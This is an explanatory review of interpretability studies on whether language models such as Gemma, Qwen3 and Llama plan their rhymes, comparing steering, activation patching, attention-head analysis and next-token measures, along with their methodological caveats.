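Hanna and Ameisen used a different kind of steering. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for a new rhyme at seven times their original strength. This changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not reliably in the smaller ones. Maar and colleagues also succeeded in steering Qwen3 at those two sizes, so the results agree on the models that both teams tested. The apparent conflict concerns smaller models, where Maar and colleagues mainly used Gemma and Llama.

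### Choosing the best layer

For each model and pair of families, Maar and colleagues tried steering at every layer and at both positions, then kept the combination with the largest effect. They describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for making this choice. If they used the test lines, the choice inflates the reported fractions, just as a similar choice inflated the newline advantage that Ma and Rui measured with probes.

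To estimate the likely size of this error, suppose a model has 80 combinations of layer and position, and steering at each has a true success rate of 50%. If the experimenter tests each combination on 1,000 independent couplets, the highest of the 80 results will be about 54% on average. The real error could be larger, since 50 couplets that share a first line are not independent. It could also be smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar results and only a few combinations are likely to be close to the best.

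An error of this size could not make a rhyme that almost never occurs appear about as often as the model's normal rhymes. It matters more when comparing fractions that are close, either between two models or between steered and unsteered text, because the unsteered fraction is not chosen as the best of several results. Choosing the best result also means that the fraction shows whether steering works at some layer and position, but not whether the model normally relies on that layer and position. Maar and colleagues therefore also report the results for each layer and position separately.

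### Amplifying the vector

The multiplier of 1.5 makes the intervention stronger than a natural change of rhyme. A multiplier of 1 would move the average line of the first family to the average of the target family, and a multiplier of 1.5 moves it 50% further. In the invented example, the average -ing line would move from $(2,3)$ to $(8,3)$. The average -air line is at $(6,3)$, and neither of the two training lines has a first coordinate above 7.

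Maar and colleagues report that multiplying the steering vector by 1 often works, but that 1.5 or 2 gives a more consistent effect. They suggest informally that the extra length compensates for errors in the estimated direction. This is plausible because only part of an inaccurate vector points towards the target rhyme, and lengthening the vector lengthens that part too. But an exaggerated signal might also override information that would normally compete with it. The steered fraction therefore measures how well a strong signal at this position can control the rhyme, and the model's own signal may have less control.

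This matters little for whether the position can influence the rhyme at all. It could distort a comparison of models, because the same multiplier may exceed the natural range by more in one model than in another. But using a single value for every model prevented the team from adjusting the strength until a weak model gave the desired result.

Other methods of steering depend more on tuning. Hanna and Ameisen found their multipliers by manual search. Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 and found that the best ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one set-up, injecting a different feature raised the target's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold, although the probability was still below 1%. Outside poetry, *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the best strength was around half the size of a layer's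 typical activation. The range of acceptable strengths was narrow, which made it hard to find one that worked across prompts.

### How much data the vector needs

Maar and colleagues tested how many training lines they needed to steer the Gemma 3 models. More lines mainly helped the less capable models. The most capable could be steered with a vector from a few lines per family, or even from a single pair of lines. The team still used 85 lines for every model to keep the comparison fair.

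Ma and Rui report that steering needs far more data than activation patching to support the same conclusion about where rhyme information takes effect in each model. This can be true even if a single pair of lines is enough at the layer where steering works best in a large model, because a reliable comparison of all layers needs more. Patching also doesn't require estimating a steering vector, because it copies an activation that the model produced for a real line.

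### Could shared tokens explain the effect?

Rhyming words often share their last letters, which could have produced the result even if the model doesn't represent rhyme. If the model's tokenizer split "night" and "light" so that both ended in the same token, a steering vector at the last-word position might only exchange that token for another.

Maar and colleagues counted how many of the distinct rhyme words in their lines form a single token:

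| Model family | Tokens in vocabulary | Rhyme words that are one token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 51% |

This makes the explanation unlikely for the Gemma models. It is weaker evidence against the explanation for Llama and Qwen, which split almost half of the words. But even when a model splits rhyming words, they do not always share a last token. Among the words that rhyme with "rare", Gemma 2 splits "flair" into "fla" and "ir", "glare" into "g" and "lare", and "despair" into "des" and "pair". Of these last tokens, only "pair" is also the last token of another word that rhymes with "rare".

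The team then repeated the analysis using only the test lines whose last word is a single token in all the models. Neither the unsteered nor the steered fractions changed much. The models rhymed slightly better on these lines, perhaps because single-token words tend to be more common.

Some models might rhyme better simply because their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, are especially similar for rhyming words. To check this, Maar and colleagues compared the similarity of last tokens within a rhyme family with the similarity across rhyme families. The values were alike for base and instruction-tuned models, and mostly alike across model sizes and model families. The exception was Gemma-3-1B, in which rhyming words have relatively dissimilar embeddings, which may contribute to its low scores.

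The checks make it unlikely that a shared token or a peculiarity of the embeddings produced the main results. Differences in vocabulary could still help explain why Gemma models rhyme so well, since a larger vocabulary may let a model learn more about each word. But they can't explain the effects of size and tuning within a family, where all the models use the same tokeniser.

### Other ways to make the vector

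Maar and colleagues also made steering vectors from a probe, rather than from an average difference. They trained the probe to classify lines by rhyme family, then subtracted its weights for one family from its weights for another. They tested this in Gemma-2-9B on a first line about a house built of "sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, the model's lines ended in "trick" or "stick". When they applied the vector for -ore at the newline, the lines ended in "core", "yore" and "lore".

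Their third method used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a public autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they found two features that tend to respond to rhymes, one to words rhyming with "night" and the other to words rhyming with "deep". They used the difference between the two features' directions as the steering vector and added it at the newline after "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". The model normally ended the next line with "keep". With steering, 832 of 1,000 second lines ended in an -ight rhyme. One ended "in the lonely, darkest night" and another "felt with all their might".

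Three ways of finding the vector all redirect the rhyme, which is reassuring because they are unlikely to share the same flaw. However, the two alternative methods were only demonstrated on individual first lines, in a model that responds well to steering at the newline. They also needed multipliers of 400 for the probe weights and 100 for the autoencoder features. These are not comparable with the 1.5 used for the average difference, because the vectors have different natural lengths. The team preferred the average difference because it comes with a natural scale, whereas the other two need tuning in each case.

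### Steering towards a single word

All of these experiments steer towards a rhyme family, so they cannot show whether the model has chosen a particular word. To test this, Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B towards either "night" or "light". The two words rhyme, so a vector that carried only their rhyme could not favour one over the other.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 couplets ending in each word, with first lines that strongly suggested it. They sampled 500 second lines from the model for each first line and kept the first line only if at least 80% ended in the intended word. Only a handful per word passed. They calculated steering vectors from these at the newline and applied them after a different first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

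Steering towards a specific word changed its probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B (apparently percentage points). Both effects were weaker than those of steering towards a rhyme family. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning for a specific word may emerge as models grow. They say steering towards single words has very little effect in the models they analysed but might work better in a larger model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

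The result fits a model that settles on the sound at the end of the first line and mostly chooses the word later. But the test is small, and the vectors came from a few prompts in each case. Those prompts also differed in subject, since lines that strongly suggest "night" are unlikely to describe the same things as lines that suggest "light", so the vectors may have carried some of that meaning as well as any plan for the word. The 50-point change in Gemma-3-27B is also substantial, and with only two models and one test line, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them comes from size.

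## Where the rhyme information is held and used

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second in every model that Maar and colleagues tested. This may have a simpler explanation than planning, which is that steering changed the model's input rather than its plan. Suppose the first line ends in "wing", and the experimenter alters the vector at that position to resemble the vector for "chair". The model might then treat the line as if it had ended in "chair". It could write most of the second line without regard to rhyme, then attend to the altered position near the end and choose a word that rhymes with "chair".

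Any model that can rhyme has to get the sound from the first line, so a last-word effect is expected whether it plans or improvises. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models work much as this objection suggests. Late in the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. When they suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, those same models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

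An effect at the newline would be harder to explain this way. The newline is the same token whatever word comes before it, so any rhyme information there must have come from an earlier position through attention. Changing the newline vector does not affect the last word of the first line, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. If the first line still ends in "wing" and the second now ends in "stair", the model must be using something stored at the newline, not simply rhyming with "wing". Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

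### Activation patching

Ma and Rui compared the two positions using activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. One of their examples begins with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Without patching, a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". A second prompt changes only "fright" to "fear".

The experimenter first runs the "fear" prompt and saves the residual stream vector at a chosen layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The experimenter then runs the "fright" prompt and, at the same layer and position, makes the substitution

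$$h_{\ell,i}^{\text{fright}} \leftarrow h_{\ell,i}^{\text{fear}}$$

All the other vectors at that layer stay the same, and the higher layers compute from the mixture. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the information in that one vector was enough to change the rhyme. A model patched at the last word wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

Unlike a steering vector, a patched vector has the strength the model gave it. But it also carries everything else the model had stored there, including the word's meaning. The choice of word pairs reduces this problem. The words in each pair are close in meaning but differ in sound, so a change in the ending is more likely to come from the rhyme than from the subject. The other four pairs are doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain.

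Ma and Rui patched each layer separately, at the last word and at the newline, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. For each combination of model, layer and position, they sampled 20 versions of the second line per pair (100 in all) and counted how many rhymed with the replacement word according to the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. The prompts they list supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model generated only the words after them.

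Two controls tested whether any disturbance at the last word would have the same effect. One replaced the vector with zeros, and the other replaced it with a vector from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. In Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, both controls produced almost no rhymes with the replacement word at any layer, while real patches for the fright and fear pair reached 90% and 96% at their best layers. The effect therefore depends on which word the vector came from.

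### Patching every layer at once

Ma and Rui also replaced the vectors at all layers of a position together. This measures how much the position as a whole can influence the rhyme:

| Model | Rhymes with the new word after last-word patch | Rhymes with the new word after newline patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
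| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The last-word results are weaker evidence about planning than they seem. Later tokens can get information about a word only through the vectors at its position. If all of those vectors come from the "fear" run, the rest of the computation proceeds almost exactly as if the prompt had contained "fear". The middle column therefore roughly measures how often each model rhymes at all. The 1% for Qwen3 0.6B probably means that it hardly ever rhymed on these prompts, not that it kept the rhyme somewhere else. The 59% for Llama-3 1B shows that a model of this size can rhyme fairly well, but a model that improvised could get the same score.

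The newline results are more informative because the first line still ends in its original word. Gemma-3-27B rhymed with the new word 67% of the time, compared with 85% when the last word itself changed. Intervening at the newline alone can therefore redirect about four-fifths as many rhymes as changing the word.

In the other 13 models the newline had little or no effect. Ma and Rui say that only the interval for Gemma-3-27B excludes zero, but their intervals for the three Qwen3 models with a 7% rate run from 3% to 14%, which also excludes zero. Chance rhymes are a likely reason for these rates, at least for the 0.6B model. Its rate was higher with the newline patch than with the last-word patch, which would be very odd if the newline held a plan derived from the last word. Patching the opening words of the second line, after the newline, never produced the new rhyme in any model.

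### The shift in Gemma-3-27B

Patching one layer at a time shows how the rhyme information moves between positions. A patch at layer 20 changes only what layers 21 and above can read from the patched position. If earlier layers have already copied the rhyme information to the newline, and the second line takes it from there, patching the last word of the first line at layer 20 won't change the rhyme.

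In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked very well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. At the same point, patching the newline began to have an effect, which peaked at layer 33, where 63% of second lines rhymed with the new word. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. The comma at the end of the first line is a separate token between the last word and the newline, and patching it did almost nothing. The newline therefore seems to have a special role, since the comma could have received the rhyme information just as easily.

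Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such shift. Ma and Rui report that last-word patches worked uniformly well across the layers of both models, while newline patches had almost no effect. Last-word patches cannot work at the final layer, however, because no later layer can use its output at an earlier position. Still, the contrast with Gemma-3-27B is clear and suggests that Qwen and Llama continue to take the rhyme directly from the last word.

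Repeating the comparison with steering vectors gave the same pattern in all three models. In Gemma-3-27B, newline steering produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. This rate may be higher than with patching because the vector was multiplied by 1.5, or because averaging over 100 lines per rhyme family removed details specific to a single line. The agreement between steering and patching matters because the two methods have different weaknesses and the steering test used many more lines.

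### Five heads that carry the rhyme to the newline

Each attention layer has many heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much one position draws on every other. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that move rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They first patched the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45, and no single head had a measurable effect.

They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. The top three put 95 to 99% of their attention on that word. Two of these are in layer 28 and one is in layer 30, where the last word begins to lose its effect. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing. When they patched the top five, all in those two layers, 46% of lines took the new rhyme.

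A head's output at the newline can also contain information from elsewhere in the line, so the researchers used a stricter test called path patching. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last-word vector replaced and recorded each chosen head's output at the newline. They then ran the unchanged "fright" prompt and inserted the recorded outputs at the newline. This changes only the information that travels from the last word, through the chosen heads, to the newline. With all five heads patched this way, the model produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the whole newline vector at the best layer.

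Two control sets of heads, one of them random, had no effect at any size. Patching the MLP outputs at the newline also had no effect. Whether exactly five heads are responsible for the effect is less certain. The rate varied between 44% and 57% for sets of five to nine heads, then fell to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. Five heads gave the highest rate, but with so few prompt pairs, differences of this size could be noise. The interval for the share recovered extends beyond 100%, so the true figure could be well below or above 90%.

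### Which other models use the newline

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions, though it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. In the rest of the 23 models they tested, newline steering had a weak effect or none.

The two studies agree on Gemma-3-27B, but Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 models, so their conclusion that only Gemma-3-27B uses the newline applies only to the three families they studied. The Gemma-2-9B result also makes size alone an unlikely explanation, since that model is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, none of which showed a substantial newline effect under patching. Something about the architecture or training of particular Gemma models may lead them to store the rhyme at the newline, but nobody has identified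 what it is.

In smaller models, a reported newline-like effect did not hold up. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, initially claimed to replicate Haiku's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the model had to finish a four-line verse whose third line ended in "about". Injecting a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised that word's probability to 0.457. Injecting it at any of the 31 earlier positions left the probability at about 0.00000005.

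The last token of the prompt comes immediately before the word the model has to choose, so this effect is not evidence of planning. In a revised version of July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the newline has no causal effect in either model. This agrees with the near-zero newline rates that Ma and Rui found in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Jacopin now claims to replicate only the finding that a single position matters.

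Jacopin also tried activation patching in Gemma 2 2B, again at the last prompt token. Replacing the vector there greatly reduced the score of the model's natural choice but never produced the target rhyme. The paper concludes that this method and five others that work on the residual stream cannot detect planning. That seems too broad even for small models, because patching at the last word of the first line worked in Llama-3 1B, and a failure at one position does not show that the information is missing from the others.

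### How the second line gets the rhyme

The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information as far as the newline. Other heads must then carry it into the second line. Maar and colleagues looked for these heads in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and chose places near the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the predictions. Two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, appeared to read the steering vector.

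To test them, the researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. They measured the effect as a logit difference, $d$. This is the model's raw score for the first token of the steered continuation minus its score for the first token of the unsteered one. A positive value means that the model prefers the steered continuation. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

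$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

They report four examples:

| Unsteered continuation | $d$ unsteered | Steered continuation | $d$ steered | $d$ with two heads patched | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | −2.6 | sun and rain | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain | −3.37 | quite sick | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | −14.5 | bathed in golden light | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
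| the day and the night | −4.94 | the ages they sing | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

In the first three examples, the two heads were enough to reverse the model's preference. In the fourth, they recovered two-thirds of the effect, but the model still favoured the unsteered continuation. The typical size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers selected positions where steering already made a large difference. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information from these heads into predictions of particular words. Patching those MLPs recovered almost all of the steering effect.

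These results help to answer the objection about a changed input. The affected words, such as "every" and "bathed", come before the rhyme, so the model uses the rhyme information before it reaches the last word. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line. The model therefore seems to prepare for its rhyme only a short distance ahead.

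The heads attend to the last word as well as the newline. Maar and colleagues suggest that newline steering is slightly weaker because the unaltered last word still supplies the original rhyme.

### Blocking attention to each position

Patching shows that information at the newline can redirect the rhyme, but not that the model needs it there. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might influence the second line only when an experimenter inserts a vector from outside the run. Removing access to a position tests whether the model relies on the information held there.

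Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, the newline or both. When they blocked both, the model could no longer complete the task well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, although it prepared best when both were available.

The model could still rhyme when the last word was blocked, and no experimenter had inserted anything at the newline. This is good evidence that the newline normally contains usable rhyme information. The newline itself must still have been able to attend to the last word, or the rhyme information could not have reached it.

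The handoff is not complete. If the last word became irrelevant once the newline had the rhyme, blocking the newline should have been very damaging, but it was not, possibly because a head's attention weights always sum to one. If a head normally divides its attention between the two positions, blocking one increases the weight on the other. The model may normally rely mainly on the newline but still be able to use the last word when the newline is blocked.

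### A rhyme feature at the newline

Some further evidence comes from the sparse autoencoder feature for -ight rhymes that Maar and colleagues had used to steer Gemma2 9B. In a sample of 100 couplets with these rhymes, the feature was systematically active on the rhyming words and at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second line, when the rhyme was complete. A feature that merely recorded the sound of the preceding word should have been active at both newlines, because both lines end in the same sound.

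A feature in Llama 3.1 8B also responds to words rhyming with "night", but at the following newline it was no more active than on words from a different rhyme family. This fits the steering results, in which steering at the newline works in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the comparison involves only one feature in each model, and the autoencoders come from different layers. Llama might store the rhyme at the newline in a form that this feature does not capture, although the steering and patching results make that less likely.

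### How much five pairs can show

The patching results come from only five pairs of words. For single-layer intervals, Ma and Rui treat the pair rather than the line as the independent unit, which is appropriate because 20 completions of one prompt are little evidence about other rhymes. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the interval for the average is 48% to 78%. For the all-layer results, they treat the 100 lines as independent, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

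A small set of pairs could also miss an effect that occurs only for some rhymes. If the newline mattered for 40% of word pairs in a model, five random pairs would all miss the effect about 8% of the time. However, the evidence against a newline effect in most models is broader. Ma and Rui's steering test covered ten rhyme families in the largest model of each model family, and Maar and colleagues used 20 pairs of rhyme families in every model. The exact figures for Gemma-3-27B, including the 90% attributed to five heads, are less certain.

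### Does planning require a separate site?

Ma and Rui conclude that every model they tested except Gemma-3-27B relies on the last word of the first line throughout generation. Models that rely on this word could still be planning, because its vector remains available to every later token and they can use the rhyme information without first copying it elsewhere. For example, a model that attends to "fright" early in the second line and chooses words that can lead to "night" is preparing for the rhyme.

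A model can rhyme well without relying on the newline. With all layers patched at the last word, Gemma-3-12B rhymed with the new word 90% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 85%, but patching the newline had no effect in Gemma-3-12B. Maar and colleagues leave open whether use of the newline helps explain why some models score better on their planning measures.

Finding rhyme information at the newline doesn't prove that the model is planning. The newline might hold only the sound "-ight", which the model uses when it reaches the end of the line. That would still be improvisation, with the information stored one or two tokens later. In Haiku, the newline contained features for particular words, which is closer to what people usually mean by a plan. Patching replaces the whole vector, so it can't show whether the vector holds a chosen word or only a sound.

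In the models that show it, the newline effect rules out the simplest version of the objection, because the ending changes even though the first rhyme word stays the same. In the other models, whether the objection holds depends on whether the first rhyme word affects the words in the second line before the final one. Ma and Rui's rates don't show this, because they measure only the rhyme at the end.

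## Measuring whether a line prepares for its rhyme

A changed rhyme is evidence only of forward planning. Backward planning concerns the words before the rhyme, which can stay the same when the rhyme changes. Suppose a model normally writes "She lay awake and thought about the king" but writes "She lay awake and thought about the night" when steered towards -ight. The first seven words suit both endings, so the new rhyme does not show that the model used any information about the rhyme before the last word.

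The earlier words may also change without becoming better suited to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore tested, in their 23 models, whether a finished line still leads to the intended rhyme when the model no longer has access to the first line. They also compared each model's predictions with and without steering at each position in the second line.

### Regenerating the last word

In the regeneration test, the model writes a second line as usual. The experimenter then deletes the first line and the last word of the second, and the model completes what remains with a new last word. The regeneration rate is the share of new words that belong to the intended rhyme family.

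Gemma2 9B's couplet about a bird's wing illustrates the test. The unsteered second line ended in "sing", so the model would receive "Soaring above where true joy will". Because "wing" is no longer in the input, any preference for "sing" must come from those six words, which could also lead to "reign" or "shine". For the line steered towards -ight, the model would receive "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which leads much more clearly to "light", although "glow" would also fit.

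For steered lines, the new word counts as a success if it belongs to the target family. Deleting the first line also removes the position where the experimenter added the steering vector, so the vector can affect the new word only through the words the model wrote while it was being steered.

Some of Gemma2 9B's other lines would probably fail the test, though a test of rhyme alone would count them as successes. After the first line about "sturdy, reddish brick", one unsteered continuation was "And stood for ages, strong against the trick". Without the first line, "wind" or "storm" would be a far more natural ending than "trick". When the researchers steered the same couplet towards -ore, one line ended "defying winter's core", where "chill" would be more natural.

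### The chance baseline

A model will sometimes regenerate a word from the intended rhyme family by chance, so Maar and colleagues use the average frequency of the other rhyme families as a baseline. The following invented counts show what the test might give for 1,000 unsteered lines written after first lines ending in -ing, and for 1,000 lines written after the same first lines with steering towards -ight.

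| Regenerated word | Unsteered lines | Lines steered towards -ight |
|---|---|---|
| -ing family | 420 | 25 |
| -ight family | 30 | 390 |
| Other eight families together | 105 | 119 |
| Any other word | 445 | 466 |

The unsteered regeneration rate is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. The nine families other than -ing account for 135 words, an average of 15 each, so the chance baseline is 1.5%. For the steered lines, the rate is 39%. The nine families other than -ight account for 144 words, an average of 16 each, so the baseline is 1.6%.

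If steering had changed only the last word of each line, deleting that word would leave the same text as before, and the model would again supply about 30 words from the -ight family. An increase from 30 to 390 in the -ight row would mean that steering had changed the earlier words in a way that favours the new rhyme.

The baseline is less reliable for a single family than for the average of all ten. Words such as "night" and "light" are common at the end of a line of verse, so a model might supply them often even after lines written for another rhyme. Let $r_{fg}$ be the share of lines written for family $f$ whose regenerated word belongs to family $g$. The regeneration rate for family $f$ is $r_{ff}$, and its baseline is

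$$b_f=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{g\neq f} r_{fg}$$

For -ight, this baseline is the average frequency of less common rhymes, so it may be too low. A stricter baseline is how often -ight words appear after lines written for the other nine families. The two baselines are equal when averaged over all ten families, because both use the same 90 values of $r_{fg}$. A very common rhyme can therefore inflate one family's result, but it cannot by itself raise the average regeneration rate above the average baseline.

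### Regeneration rates across models

Regeneration rates were generally higher in larger models than in smaller ones, and in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Within each model, the steered rate was close to the unsteered one, and in Gemma3 27B this was also true for individual rhyme families. Restricting the first lines to those whose last word is a single token in every model made little difference.

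The close match supports the claim that steering changes both the rhyme and the preparation for it. The match alone does not show that there is much preparation, because two equally low rates would match just as well. Hanna and Ameisen, who consider such preparation hard to quantify, ran a related comparison in Qwen3 models and got a mostly negative result.

Differences between models are harder to interpret because the regeneration rate, like the steered fraction, depends on how often a model rhymes. Suppose two models prepare equally well, so each regenerates the intended family for half of the lines that rhyme and 2% of those that do not. If one model rhymes 90% of the time and the other 40%, their regeneration rates are about 45% and 21%, and the difference comes only from how often they rhyme. Larger and instruction-tuned models also rhyme more, which could explain part of the trend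 in regeneration.

Counting only the lines that rhyme would remove this problem but create another. A model that improvises might write 1,000 lines without regard to the rhyme. In half of them, the words happen to allow an -ight ending, and the model would regenerate one 20% of the time. In the other half, it never would. The regeneration rate over all the lines is then 10%.

Suppose that, with the first line visible, the model rhymes in 450 of the 500 suitable lines and in 50 of the others. Among these 500 rhymed lines, the regeneration rate is 90 out of 500, or 18%. The rate has almost doubled even though the model prepared for nothing, because lines that happened to suit the rhyme were more likely to rhyme and are therefore overrepresented among the rhymed lines. It is therefore better to report the rate over all lines, alongside the rhyming rate.

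### Comparing predictions with and without steering

The other four measures use the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Maar and colleagues run the model twice on a couplet it wrote without steering. In one run, they add the steering vector at the end of the first line. They then compare the two runs' predictions at each position in the second line. Because the text is identical in both runs, a difference late in the line cannot result from the steered model having written different words earlier.

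The simplest measure is the share of positions where steering changes the most probable next token. In one example, steering Gemma3 27B from an -ee rhyme to an -ight rhyme changed the most probable token after "Now" from "it" to "all".

A change of top token can reflect a large shift in the probabilities or a tiny one. Maar and colleagues therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distributions. If $P$ is the unsteered distribution and $Q$ the steered one, it is

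$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. It becomes large when steering makes tokens that the unsteered model favours much less probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a vocabulary of two tokens, let the unsteered probabilities be $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the steered ones $(0.2, 0.8)$. Then

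$$D(P\|Q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.354-0.208\approx 1.15$$

The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping them gives a divergence of about 1.36. Maar and colleagues count a divergence above 1 as high, so this position would qualify. Their second measure is the share of positions in the line with a high divergence.

The top-token and KL measures can disagree in either direction. A shift from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$ changes the top token, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A shift from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$ leaves the top token unchanged, but the divergence is about 1.18. In the Gemma3 27B example, the top tokens differed after "Now", while the divergence was still below 1. At a comma later in the line, the top tokens differed and the divergence was above 1.

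### How early the predictions change

The last two measures record where in the line the predictions first differ. One uses the first position where the top token changes, and the other uses the first position where the divergence is high. Both give the position as a percentage of the line's tokens, counted from the end, so a higher figure means an earlier change. The original plan on Manifund was to record the average index of the first affected token, but a percentage is easier to compare between long and short lines.

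Suppose that in a line of ten tokens, the top token changes at positions 3, 6, 9 and 10, and the divergence is high at positions 6 and 10. The share of changed top tokens is 40% and the share of high divergences is 20%. Seven tokens follow the first changed top token and four follow the first high divergence, so the onset measures are 70% and 40%.

Like the regeneration rate, the probability measures were generally higher for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones. The exception was onset, which differed much less between model sizes than the other measures did. This suggests that small models begin to respond to the new rhyme about as early in the line as large ones, but the response affects fewer of their predictions or does less to prepare for the rhyme.

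Onset may also vary little because a single changed prediction determines it. Suppose a disturbance, whatever its content, has a 10% chance of changing the top token at each position. About 41% of ten-token lines would then have a changed prediction in their first five positions, and 65% would have one somewhere in the line. These accidental changes would hide some of the real differences between models. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often such changes occur.

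### The Gemma2 base models

The base Gemma2 models had unusually high KL scores, but their other scores were not similarly high. Maar and colleagues suggest that the fixed threshold of 1 may interact with some property of these models. They recalculated some of their correlations without the base Gemma2 models.

The sharpness of a model's predictions is one property that could have this effect. If one of two tokens has a raw score one point higher than the other, and steering reverses their order, the probabilities change from about $(0.73, 0.27)$ to $(0.27, 0.73)$, a KL divergence of 0.46. In a second model with raw scores twice as large, the same reversal changes the probabilities from about $(0.88, 0.12)$ to $(0.12, 0.88)$, a divergence of 1.52. Steering changes the top token in both models, but only the second exceeds the threshold. A high KL score therefore need not mean more planning,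 although it is unknown whether sharpness had this effect in the Gemma2 base models.

Another difficulty is that steering vectors differ in length between models. Jacopin used a version of the same method and found rhyme vectors of length 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying each vector by 1.5 therefore changes the models by very different amounts, which Jacopin argues confounds comparisons between models.

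Raw length may exaggerate the problem. A model with longer activations tends to have longer differences between them, and the same vector has less effect on a long activation than on a short one. However, Jacopin compared models after matching the size of the change, and still found that steering made Llama 3.2 3B rhyme less often and Gemma 2 2B more often. The Llama result appears to come from only about 20 lines, since six lost rhymes reduced its rhyming rate from 60% to 30%. Comparing the probability measures between positions or layers of one model is still safer than comparing them between model families. The unsteered regeneration rate avoids the problem because it involves no steering vector.

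### How the measures correlate

Maar and colleagues calculated correlations in two ways. One treated each combination of a prompt and a model as a separate case, and the other compared models after averaging over prompts. In the full data, all the measures correlated with how often the model rhymed correctly. The researchers conclude that the ability to rhyme and planning for a rhyme occur together. They add that the measures cover logically independent aspects of planning, such as how soon it begins, how strongly it affects the predictions, and how well the resulting words lead to the rhyme.

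These correlations are weaker evidence of planning than they may appear. A model that rarely rhymes has little rhyme information for steering to change, so all its scores are likely to be low. Even in the invented model that improvised, rhyming and regeneration were correlated because some lines happened to suit the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues then kept only cases in which the model rhymed reliably both with and without steering. In these cases the measures were less correlated, and the two onset measures became especially independent of the rest. Much of the agreement in the full data may therefore come from the difference between cases where the model rhymes and cases where it does not. Among reliable rhymes, an early response to the rhyme did not necessarily mean better preparation. In some examples, the model wrote a suitable rhyme word before the line would naturally have ended.

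A good reason not to combine the measures into one planning score is that a model could respond early but badly, or late but well. A late but good response is plausible if most of the preparation happens in a short phrase just before the rhyme, as when "golden" prepares for "light".

### What a change in the middle of the line shows

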